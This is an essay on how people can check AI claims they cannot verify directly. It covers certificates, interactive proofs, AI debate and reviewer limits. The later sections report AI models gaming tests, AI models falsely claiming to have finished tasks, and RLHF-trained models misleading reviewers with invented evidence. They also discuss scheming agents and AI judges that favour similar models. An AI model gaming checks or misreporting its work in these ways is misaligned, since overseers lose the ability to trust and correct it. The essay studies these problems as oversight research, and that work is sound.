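# AI claims about the world that people cannot check

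## Which claims outrun checking, and how they differ from an AI's claims about itself

AI systems now make many statements that their users cannot easily check. They produce proofs of more than a thousand pages, forecast events ten years away, estimate what would have happened under a different policy, and write more code than their users will ever read. Each of these outputs contains a *claim about the world*, which is a statement by an AI whose truth depends on facts outside it, such as a theorem, a future event or the behaviour of a program. A *claim about itself* is a statement by an AI about its own beliefs, confidence, intentions or working. The two often appear in one sentence. A system that reports "I checked every case, and the theorem holds" makes one claim of each kind, and the theorem may hold even if the system skipped half the cases.

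To verify a claim is to establish whether it is true without taking the speaker's word for it. The *verifier*, which may be a person, a program, an experiment or another AI, compares the claim with *ground truth*, the correct answer obtained independently of the AI under test. Before the comparison, someone has to settle what the claim means. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021), a study of how society might hold AI systems to standards of truth, gives the example of "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world", which is true if "biggest" means tallest but false if it means largest in volume.

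The *asymmetry* is the thesis that an AI's claims about the world are easier for others to verify than its claims about itself. In its strongest form, the thesis holds that third parties can examine the facts that make a claim about the world true or false. A chemist who distrusts an AI's account of a reaction can run the reaction without knowing how the AI works, who trained it or whether anyone gains from the answer. Similarly, the validity of a proof doesn't depend on the honesty of whoever presents it. A claim about oneself, by contrast, has usually had only the speaker's word to support it. When a system reports that it is unsure, or that it meant no harm, others have no comparable experiment to run.

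Evans and colleagues write that an AI's statements about itself, which they call "self-regarding", would become directly testable if researchers had reliable tools for reading a system's internal states. Without such tools, a verifier has only indirect evidence, such as whether the system acts in line with the beliefs it professes, and Evans and colleagues expect that evidence to be insufficient in many cases. Petruzella (2026), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, describes a further problem caused by training, a "credibility trap" in which training a system to deny having experiences makes its denials suspect, and training it to claim experiences, or to profess uncertainty about them, makes those statements suspect too.

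An AI's claims about itself face a further requirement that its claims about the world do not. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), an experimental study of whether language models' self-descriptions deserve belief, counts a self-description as introspection only if it is accurate and was caused by the thing it describes. A correct description that the model merely picked up from its training text does not qualify. Mathematical proofs have no such requirement, since a correct proof is valid even if a system found it by luck.

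The asymmetry is a matter of degree, however, because some of an AI's claims about itself can be tested from outside. If a system says it can tell two inputs apart, people can test it on those inputs. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of AI evaluation, proves that a suitable test will catch a system that falsely claims this ability, but that no test of behaviour can refute a false denial, because a system with the ability can behave exactly as a weaker one would. Petruzella notes that researchers who study calibration (the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) also treat reports of uncertainty as data. He accepts that the asymmetry between factual claims and claims about experience is real, but thinks it less decisive than it first appears. Human self-reports can be unreliable too. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a paper on when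 machine self-reports should count as evidence, cites the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who found in 1977 that people confidently report causes of their own behaviour in situations where the report cannot be tracking the cause.

### Truthfulness and honesty

*Truthful AI* defines a system as *truthful* if it states only what is true, *honest* if it states only what it believes, and *undeluded* if it believes only what is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. Honesty alone does not guarantee truthfulness, because an honest system with false beliefs can state falsehoods in good faith.

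Evans and colleagues recommend that standards for AI aim at truthfulness, and one of their main reasons is that outsiders can judge it more easily than honesty. They call truthfulness a "less fraught" concept because a verifier can apply it without knowing what it means for an AI to believe something. Judging honesty requires comparing what the system states with what it believes, and they think it "very difficult to evaluate the honesty of an arbitrary AI system". A developer who wanted a system that could lie undetected might build one whose workings nobody can interpret. Training might also produce such a system unintentionally, if the system earned more reward by getting around the honesty checks.

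They have two other worries about honesty as a standard. First, a company can deceive the public through a spokesperson who sincerely repeats something her colleagues know to be false. A large network of AI components could mislead people in the same way, without any component stating something it disbelieves. The second worry is what they call "strategic delusion". If training rewards both honesty and some useful falsehood, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. A test of truthfulness would still catch this, because the statement would be false.

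The argument that truthfulness is easier to judge from outside depends on the verifier being able to tell when a statement is false, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge. If an AI understands a topic better than its evaluators do, it may make claims that they cannot verify. They can penalise such claims, in which case users lose the benefit of the AI's better understanding, or accept them, in which case the AI is free to lie. In 2021 this seemed to be a future problem, because groups of human experts could outdo AI on almost all questions. Even with AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structure of proteins, scientists could test any single prediction in the laboratory. As an extreme case, Evans and colleagues imagine a hunter-gatherer who has to judge the statement that birds evolved from dinosaurs. The statement is about the world, and the evidence for it is in museums that anyone may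 visit, but that doesn't help him much.

### Four obstacles to checking

People may be unable to check a claim about the world for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

People cannot check some claims because they lack the expertise. Chess programs, for example, play far better than any human. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that people can still see which program won a game, but cannot establish whether a particular mid-game move was right.

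Some claims can't be checked until long after they are made. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a World Cup three years away, even a more capable verifier couldn't score the forecast until the tournament is over.

Some claims have no observable answer. Suppose a court asks a model whether a suspect would commit another crime if released. The model predicts that he would, and the judge jails him, so no one will ever observe what he would have done if free. Estimates of what a different policy would have achieved have the same problem.

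Some claims are hard to check because there are too many of them, even though each might be easy to check on its own. Suppose a system states a plain falsehood in response to one question in a thousand. Evans and colleagues calculate that an evaluator would need at least thousands of questions to measure that rate, and they consider it impractical to judge so many answers by hand.

When a claim can't be checked yet, waiting solves the problem if the answer arrives in time to be useful. When there are too many claims to check, more staff or better software can reduce the backlog. A claim that baffles a layman may be routine for a specialist. Sometimes the AI can also supply extra material, such as a machine-checkable proof, that lets people check a claim they could not have worked out themselves. None of these remedies works for a claim about an outcome that never occurs. Fluri and colleagues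 similarly distinguish ground truth that is expensive to obtain from ground truth that is beyond human knowledge.

The obstacles also combine. A ten-year forecast of what will happen if a government adopts some law takes years to check, and if the government never adopts the law, there will be no outcome to check the forecast against.

### Opaque, uncheckable or merely unchecked

People who say that "nobody can check" an AI's claim may mean that nobody can follow the reasoning behind it, that nobody can check the conclusion, or that nobody has checked it yet. These meanings are easy to confuse, and a case from medicine shows how they differ.

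Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained neural networks at Google on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. A journal published the work in 2018. The networks predicted age, blood pressure and smoking from the photograph alone, and they also predicted the patient's sex. On test photographs from two separate groups, of 12,026 and 999 patients, the score for sex was an AUC of 0.97. This figure gives the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen photograph of one sex above a randomly chosen photograph of the other in the right order. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1. (It is not the share of correct answers, though *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) loosely reports it as an accuracy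 of 97%.)

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of retinal photographs and asked which was the man's. The doctors chose correctly 51.6% of the time, no better than chance. Nor could anyone say how the network told men's eyes from women's. Poplin and colleagues mapped the image regions that mattered most to the prediction. The maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, but didn't show what doctors should look for there.

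Although the AI's reasoning was opaque, its conclusions were easy to check because each patient's sex was in the record. Someone who knew nothing about retinas could have marked every answer.

The result could be checked, but for a time nobody had repeated it. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) complained in a letter, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, that it had "yet to be replicated". Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, then built a separate model and reached an AUC of 0.93 on patients from UK Biobank, a large British health study that had also supplied part of the Google data. On a harder test, using 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, the model was right 78.6% of the time. It was right for 85.4% of eyes with a healthy fovea, the spot of sharpest vision,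 but only 69.4% of eyes with disease there. Comparing the model's predictions with patients' recorded sex exposed this weakness while its reasoning was still obscure.

An opaque claim can also become easier to check. Delavari and colleagues trained a network on the same task, with far fewer photographs and weaker results. They studied visualisations of what it responded to and wrote down 14 guesses about how male and female retinas differ. Nine guesses held up on 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again on 400 more. For instance, the blood vessels in men's eyes branched more and the area around the optic disc was darker. After about 15 minutes of training on such features, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9%, and a group of non-experts did equally well. The best networks still score far higher and may rely on features that nobody has yet described.

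Even here the ground truth was a stand-in. UK Biobank took each participant's sex from a central registry, and some participants later amended the entry. For one photograph in the test set of Korot and colleagues, the recorded sex and the genetic sex disagreed. The model's answer matched the genetic sex but was scored as an error. One photograph proves little, but it illustrates a problem that worries Manheim in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*. He imagines a system that detects a cancer that no doctor can see on the scan. If the system is scored against the doctors' verdicts, it looks worse than they do. The claim could be checked against the patient's diagnosis a year later, but Manheim thinks it unlikely that anyone would go back to compare.

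Other claims rest on reasons that anyone can follow but have no outcome to check them against. A prediction that a suspect will reoffend may be one of these, because once a judge has jailed him, no one can observe whether he would have reoffended if released.

People hold four views on whether an AI's claims about the world remain easier to check than its claims about itself once AI exceeds human expertise. The first is that claims about the world stay open to outside checking. The second is that a claim nobody has checked rests on trust in the AI, much as the AI's claims about itself do. The third is that people can test the source when they cannot test the claim. The fourth is a proposal to test whether the model believes what it states. The evidence that separates these views concerns what a machine-checked proof establishes, whether review can keep pace with AI-written research papers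 and code, how anyone can assess long-range forecasts and counterfactual estimates, and how well judges do in experiments when they know less than the AI they are judging.

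## The view that claims about the world stay open to outside checking

People who hold this view accept that AI may come to know far more than anyone who checks its work, but they think a checker doesn't need to know as much as the AI. Solving a hard Sudoku may take an hour, but confirming that a finished grid is right takes a minute, whoever filled it in. If the same is true of proofs, programs and scientific results, people can keep testing an AI's claims about the world long after they can no longer produce such work themselves.

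Jan Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, argued that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many fields. Leike then worked at OpenAI on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. His examples include football spectators, who can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers, who can compare phones they could never build. His most detailed example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimated that writing a paper for it takes over 1,000 hours, while its four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the conference rejects most submissions, and two committees deciding at random at the same rate would also agree more than half the time. Reviewers can also agree with each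 other while missing the same mistake.

Leike lists some exceptions to the principle that checking something is easier than producing it. Writing your signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is yours, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether a string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he grants these cases and says that what matters is whether the principle fails for anything people want to check. He claims that it holds for academic research.

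In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The asymmetry in the title is between checking an answer and finding one. His proposal rests on how reinforcement learning works: a system tries many answers and gets a reward for the good ones. This training works best when people agree on what counts as a good answer, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the checks track quality closely, and answers can be ranked rather than only passed or failed. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions and keeps those that score well. One problem it worked on was finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side one. People can measure an arrangement it proposes without understanding how it got there.

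If Wei is right, AI should overtake people soonest in the fields where its answers are easiest to check. Chess fits this pattern. Manheim notes that people can rank even superhuman chess programs by having them play each other, and he expects mathematics to stay measurable too, because people can check a proof that no human could have found. He also sees a reason for doubt, because skills learned in checkable fields may carry over into fields where nobody can check the results.

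Wei himself gives exceptions. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits people. People can sometimes make checking easier by preparing for it. Reading through a program for errors is tedious, but a good set of test cases, once written, will check any number of programs quickly.

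### Certificates and claims of absence

The extra material that an AI can supply to make its claim cheap to check is a *certificate*. A small logic problem shows how one works. Suppose x and y are each either true or false, and an AI claims that some choice of the two meets three conditions:

- x or y
- not x, or y
- x, or not y

The certificate is the choice to make x and y both true. The verifier checks each of the three conditions. The first and third hold because x is true, and the second holds because y is true. With a thousand variables and ten thousand conditions, finding a choice that works might be hopeless, but checking one would still take only about ten thousand steps.

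NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find. Leike cites this belief to support his principle.

Now add a fourth condition, "not x, or not y". No choice meets all four.

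| x | y | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | not x, or not y |
| true | false | not x, or y |
| false | true | x, or not y |
| false | false | x or y |

To confirm by brute force that no choice of values for the variables works, the verifier must rule out every choice. If each variable has two possible values, n variables give 2ⁿ choices. For 100 variables, a computer that tried a billion choices a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

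Sometimes the verifier can take a shortcut. In this example, the first two conditions together force y to be true and the last two force it to be false, so the verifier can see at once that the conditions conflict. But nobody knows of a type of short certificate that works for every such set of conditions, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

"This code has no bugs" is a claim of absence. A single input on which the program fails refutes it. To confirm it, a verifier must establish that the program behaves correctly on every input, and a program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs. Many of the assurances people most want from an AI are also claims of absence, such as that a drug has no dangerous interactions or that a plan has no hidden catch.

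### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth (2022), in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, argues that people think checking a solution is generally easier than producing one because they look only at NP. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the halting problem. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

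In the long exchange that followed the post, one critic replied that a customer who asks for a program that halts, and gets one whose behaviour is unclear, can send it back and ask for one that obviously halts. Another complained that the producer in Wentworth's example had never backed up the claim, and that a verifier may reject any program that comes without a manageable proof. This seems right but incomplete. Another example from the exchange was a large number made by multiplying two primes. A stranger would find it very hard to confirm that the number has exactly two prime factors, but whoever made it can make the check easy by handing over the factors.

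Wentworth's defenders replied that adversaries make checking hard. Someone who wants to hide a flaw in a program can concentrate on one spot, while the reviewer has to check every spot. The defenders also argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything, and that almost nobody would agree to review if missing an error carried the death penalty. The critic replied that nobody would write papers either if making an error carried the same penalty.

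The critic's best reply was to bring in a second AI to point out faults. It is very hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but easy to confirm a correct report of one, if necessary by using the hole to break in. He had looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking code that hides malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out. Others were not persuaded. One wrote that if there were flaws people couldn't recognise even when shown them, people would mostly fail to notice those cases, so their apparent rarity is little evidence that they are rare. Another observed that if an AI keeps finding faults, its users can never say that none are left.

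When a fault-finding AI reports no faults, that is evidence that the code is sound only if the AI would have found and reported any that existed. Leike concedes a similar problem with code that people dare not run because it might attack the computer it runs on. He thinks that if people can't test a program, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

### Questioning a stronger prover

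A verifier can ask questions rather than wait for complaints. In an *interactive proof*, a weak verifier asks unpredictable questions of an untrusted *prover* that may be far more powerful. The best-known method is the *sumcheck protocol*, which *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) credits to Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan. The protocol lets the verifier check the sum of a polynomial over all inputs of 0s and 1s without adding up the terms.

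Sums of this kind can express claims that something does not exist. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the condition "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, which equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. Other conditions can be written the same way. The product of all these expressions is 1 for a choice of values that meets every condition and 0 for any other, so adding it up over all choices counts the ones that work. The claim that no choice works then becomes the claim that the sum is 0.

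A smaller example is the polynomial g(x, y) = xy + x. Its values at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 0, 0, 1 and 2, which add up to 3. All arithmetic is modulo 97, meaning that each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 97, so the verifier has 97 numbers to choose from.

1. The prover claims that the sum is 3. To support this, it adds up g over both values of y while leaving x open, and sends the result, 3X. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 0 and 3, and confirms that they add up to 3.
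2. The verifier picks a number at random, say 5, and puts it into 3X to get 15. The prover must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 15. It sends 5Y + 5. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 5 and 10, and confirms that they add up to 15.
3. The verifier picks another random number, say 4, and puts it into 5Y + 5 to get 25. It then works out g(5, 4) for itself, which is 20 + 5 = 25. The two agree, and the verifier accepts.

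Suppose instead that the prover claims a sum of 4. It can't send the true line, 3X, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. It has to send a different line, such as 2X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 3. But two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and these meet only at X = 1. If the verifier picks 5, the false line gives 11 where the true one gives 15, and the prover now has to defend the false value 11. It might send 3Y + 4, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. That line meets the true one, 5Y + 5, only at Y = 48. If the verifier picks 4, the prover's line gives 16 but g(5, 4) is 25, so the verifier rejects.

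In each round, at most one of the 97 possible random numbers lets a false sum go undetected. The chance that the verifier accepts a false sum is therefore at most 2/97, or about 2%, which matches the general bound in Jonathan Katz's lecture slides, *ZK Proofs*. Using a larger prime or repeating the protocol lowers this chance. If the verifier runs the protocol three times with fresh random numbers and rejects after any failure, the chance of accepting a false claim is less than 1 in 100,000.

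The verifier must keep each random number secret until the prover has answered, because a prover that knew the number would be 5 could send a false line that meets the true one at 5. The verifier must also check that each polynomial the prover sends has a degree no higher than the problem allows. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) explains that the security proof relies on this check, because a polynomial of higher degree can cross the true one in more places.

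The protocol saves no work with only two variables, but with 100 the verifier reads 100 short polynomials and evaluates g once instead of adding up 2¹⁰⁰ terms. The guarantee also holds for any prover, and lecture notes from MIT define the soundness of an interactive proof as a limit on the success of even a malicious and all-powerful one. This is the best support for the view. A more intelligent prover is no better at passing off a false claim, because its success depends on the verifier's random choices. Building on this protocol, Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

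An honest prover, however, has to compute the polynomials it sends, which in general means adding up the 2¹⁰⁰ terms, and no physical machine could do that. An AI that reached a correct conclusion through experience or a good guess might be unable to answer the verifier's questions.

### Debate between AIs

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a method that could also work for questions in ordinary language. Two AIs answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each AI for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that in these debates "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

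In one example, two debaters advise a traveller on where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob recommends Bali, which is warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that the debaters think will decide the matter, not a full list of each place's merits.

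Counting prime numbers shows more exactly how a debate narrows a dispute. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. Bob asks her to split the total, and she says there are four from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. The first figure is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the two, and she splits them into one prime in 12 and 13 and one in 14 and 15. He challenges the second, so she has to name the prime, and she picks 15. The judge, who until now has only checked that Alice's figures add up, sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. The same debate over all numbers of up to 100 binary digits would take about 100 rounds.

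Irving and colleagues proved that a judge limited to quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE by judging a perfectly played debate. The same judge can settle problems in P when working alone, and problems in NP when given a certificate by a single AI. Each further round of reply and counter-reply extends the range of problems the judge can settle.

The judge also needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate about a computation in which Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob either accepts the whole computation or points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads only Bob's choice, that step and its two inputs. For a computation of about a million steps, this comes to 23 bits, slightly less than three characters of plain text.

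These theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power who never make a bad move, and a judge who decides the final point correctly. Irving and colleagues call the link between their theorem and human debates an analogy. They consider it an empirical question whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in a given setting, and later researchers have tested this with human judges.

### Obfuscated arguments

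The assumption of unlimited computing power turned out to be important. Barnes and Christiano (2020) reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side can find. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors remain unknown. A quick test shows that it is not prime, without revealing any factor. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims must be false, but she can't tell which without factoring the number. She can only tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, and her opponent can say the same about her argument.

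Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would fool anyone for long, since the judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. They were more troubled by debates about physics problems, where they saw no way to tell dishonest arguments from honest ones. Honest arguments, too, can be long and can fail because of a single bad step. They concluded that people can trust a debate only if the argument is short enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make its conclusion false.

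One solution is to require debaters to write out their whole argument, with every step in a form that a human could judge. Under this requirement, the honest debater in the protocol of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) can win with a limited amount of computation. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be impossibly long even when the AI's own reasoning was short.

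*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability he assigns to each. Alice then picks one whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that claim. If she is right, she earns points in proportion to the size of Bob's error. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate.

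Suppose Alice offers ten supporting claims, one of them false, and neither she nor Bob, the other debater, can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice has to pick one, and she will most likely pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If she does this again with ten more claims, his error shrinks to about one point. She therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw that she can't find either. An honest Alice who knows that all ten claims are true does better, because she can pick whichever one Bob has rated too low and prove it.

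Alice can count on winning only with an argument that survives small doubts about its steps, because Bob can defeat some correct arguments by expressing a little doubt about every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the *stability* requirement. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. At least a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the majority, so if each has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most 4%. But if a proof has a thousand steps, all of them necessary, a 1% doubt about each leaves no assurance about the conclusion. If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this safer than accepting a false claim, which could come with an argument that looks the same.

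Even for stable arguments, the guarantee covers Bob's average performance over many questions, so the judge may still get individual ones wrong. The theorem proves that a good enough estimator exists but doesn't provide a practical way to build one. The procedure in the proof requires the true answers at every step, and developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds an estimator as good. The main result in an earlier preprint was wrong because of a faulty definition of stability, which three of the current authors, Chen, Li and Xun, found and corrected. The corrected version dates from July 2026.

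### Claims that can be stated exactly

These methods can check only exact claims, such as whether the sum of g is 3 or whether 15 is prime. People in the exchange over Wentworth's post discussed a more ordinary task, making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A customer can easily check a twelve-inch pile, but for a pile of 6.0000001 inches she needs very precise instruments and has to decide what "tall" means for a heap of loose grains. She can avoid the problem by asking for a taller pile, but only if the producer can supply one.

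Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using different methods for different claims. Debaters would have to prove their mathematical claims in Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs, and would use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Tom Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents of all kinds will soon come with a list of properties that AI systems have verified, as already happens with some proofs and programs. His sample list includes "Logically consistent", "Central idea is novel" and "The writing is readable". A reader can confirm a contradiction that an AI points out, but two careful readers may disagree about whether a text is readable, and further questions won't show that either is mistaken.

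Debate also needs evidence that the judge can eventually look at. Irving and colleagues note that two AIs can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. The claim that software has "no bugs" has a definite meaning only after someone writes a *specification*, an exact statement of what the program is supposed to do. If the specification leaves out something the user cares about, a program can meet it on every input and still do harm.

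## The view that unchecked claims about the world rest on trust in the speaker

A hospital pharmacist asks an AI whether two drugs are safe to take together. The AI answers yes, attaches a 400-page analysis, and adds that it went through every published trial and is confident of the result. She has ten minutes. The facts about the drugs lie outside the AI, and somebody could examine them, but she can't do so in the time she has. Some people think that for a reader in her position the asymmetry has disappeared. Their argument runs as follows:

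1. The pharmacist can't check the analysis, so she accepts the answer because the AI reports that it did the work and is confident.
2. "I went through every trial" and "I am confident" are claims about the AI itself.
3. Her belief that the drugs are safe is therefore no better supported than her belief in what the AI reports about itself.

Two papers support the idea that people who can't check an AI's work end up trusting the AI. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, consider formal proofs that are too long for people to inspect, and conclude that "we are forced to trust the AI system we were trying to evaluate". This is too strong for proofs, since a proof checker can accept a long proof without anyone trusting its author, but most claims have no such checker. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You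 Think*, imagine people who have too many AI-written papers to read, so they let an AI pick out the important ones and have to trust its judgement. Neither paper argues that such trust amounts to believing the AI's claims about itself, which is a further inference.

The conclusion follows only if the pharmacist has no other evidence, and she may have plenty. The computer's records may show whether the AI opened the trials. Other people may have reviewed the analysis, other AIs may agree with it, and the AI may have been right about other drugs. Defenders of the conclusion have to show that such evidence gets weaker as AI gets better, and their case is strongest for human review and agreement between AIs. But the argument also understates her problem, because even if the AI read every trial and its confidence is sincere, it may have misunderstood what it read.

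### Why reviewers may miss an AI's mistakes

Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, examine a plan to hand AI safety research over to AI. Each generation of AI agents would do the research needed to judge whether the next generation is safe. The research would end in an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not "scheming", which means pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming, so the failure they describe can happen without sabotage.

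Parts of this research are easy to mark, such as writing the code for an experiment. Other parts have no clear standard of success, and human judgement about them is systematically flawed. For example, someone has to decide how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a much stronger one. Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons why errors in such work would be harder to find if an AI made them:

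- Training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain are mostly of the kind that reviewers miss.
- AI makes mistakes that people wouldn't. An agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which gives the test away to the model that is taking it. Reviewers who are looking for human mistakes may not notice.
- The research may depend on arguments that no human can follow.
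- Agents with the same training data and methods tend to go wrong in the same places, more so than human researchers do.

They also mention volume. AI can produce research faster than people can read it, and hurried reviewers miss more.

Human scientists have made lasting mistakes too. Most physicists in the 19th century believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues think physics recovers from its errors because physicists can test their ideas and try again. Safety researchers may not get a second try, because they might discover that an assessment was too optimistic only after someone has released a dangerous AI.

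This is mostly an argument about the future. As present evidence, Bowkis and colleagues cite figures that developers have published about their own models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The second figure is directly relevant to the pharmacist's case, because "I have finished" is a claim about the AI's own work. But impossible tasks are an extreme case, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

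### Errors that pass review

Training for approval can make reviewers less effective without their noticing. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 results, 100 of them false. Reviewers recognise and reject 80 of the false results and accept everything else. Developers then train the AI on these verdicts, which teaches it to avoid the mistakes that reviewers catch but not the ones they miss. If it still makes 100 errors, reviewers might now catch only 20 of them.

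| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False results | 100 | 100 |
| False results that reviewers catch | 80 | 20 |
| Results that reviewers accept | 920 | 980 |
| False results among those accepted | 20 (2.2%) | 80 (8.2%) |

Accepted results are now almost four times as likely to be false, but reviewers find 20 errors instead of 80, so they would naturally conclude that the AI had improved. If they assume they still catch 80% of errors, they will estimate that the AI made 25 and that they missed five.

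The example is pessimistic because it holds the number of errors at 100, when training may well remove some errors altogether. But if reviewers catch only 20% of errors, training would have to reduce them to about 27 or fewer per 1,000 results for the accepted results to be as reliable as they were at the start.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) observed an effect of this kind in small models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers people approve of. In one experiment, a model read a passage of a few thousand words, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Reviewers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. After the training, their approval rate rose by six percentage points, but the model was hardly more accurate. On questions that the model got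 wrong both before and after training, reviewers accepted 41.0% of its answers before and 65.1% after. The trained model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

A second experiment used programming problems and gave reviewers ten minutes for each program. Their verdicts were wrong 31.3% of the time before the model was trained and 45.7% after. The trained model wrote programs that were harder to read, and some passed all the reviewers' tests but failed others. This result is partly due to the design, because reviewers in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest ones. The models were also very small by current standards, and reviewers with more time might have done better. Still, nobody set out to train a model that misleads people, and the reward in the first experiment came from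 a model of careful human judgements.

### When several AIs agree

A reader who doubts one AI can ask others. If three AIs are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together on about one question in 2,000. But if they always make the same mistakes, all three will be wrong together 8% of the time, and asking the second and third adds no information.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would pick the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. Suppose they in fact agree on 80%. Their agreement exceeds chance by 14.7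 points out of a possible 34.7, which gives a score of 0.42. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. (The full measure also takes account of the probability that each model gives to each option.)

Among 130 models, the more accurate ones had higher similarity scores, even when Goel and colleagues compared each model only with other developers' models. They also found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. One judge rated a small model from its own family 71% correct and a rival 67%, although the rival had done better on a version of the test with known answers. Goel and colleagues measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and they don't claim to have shown what causes the trend.

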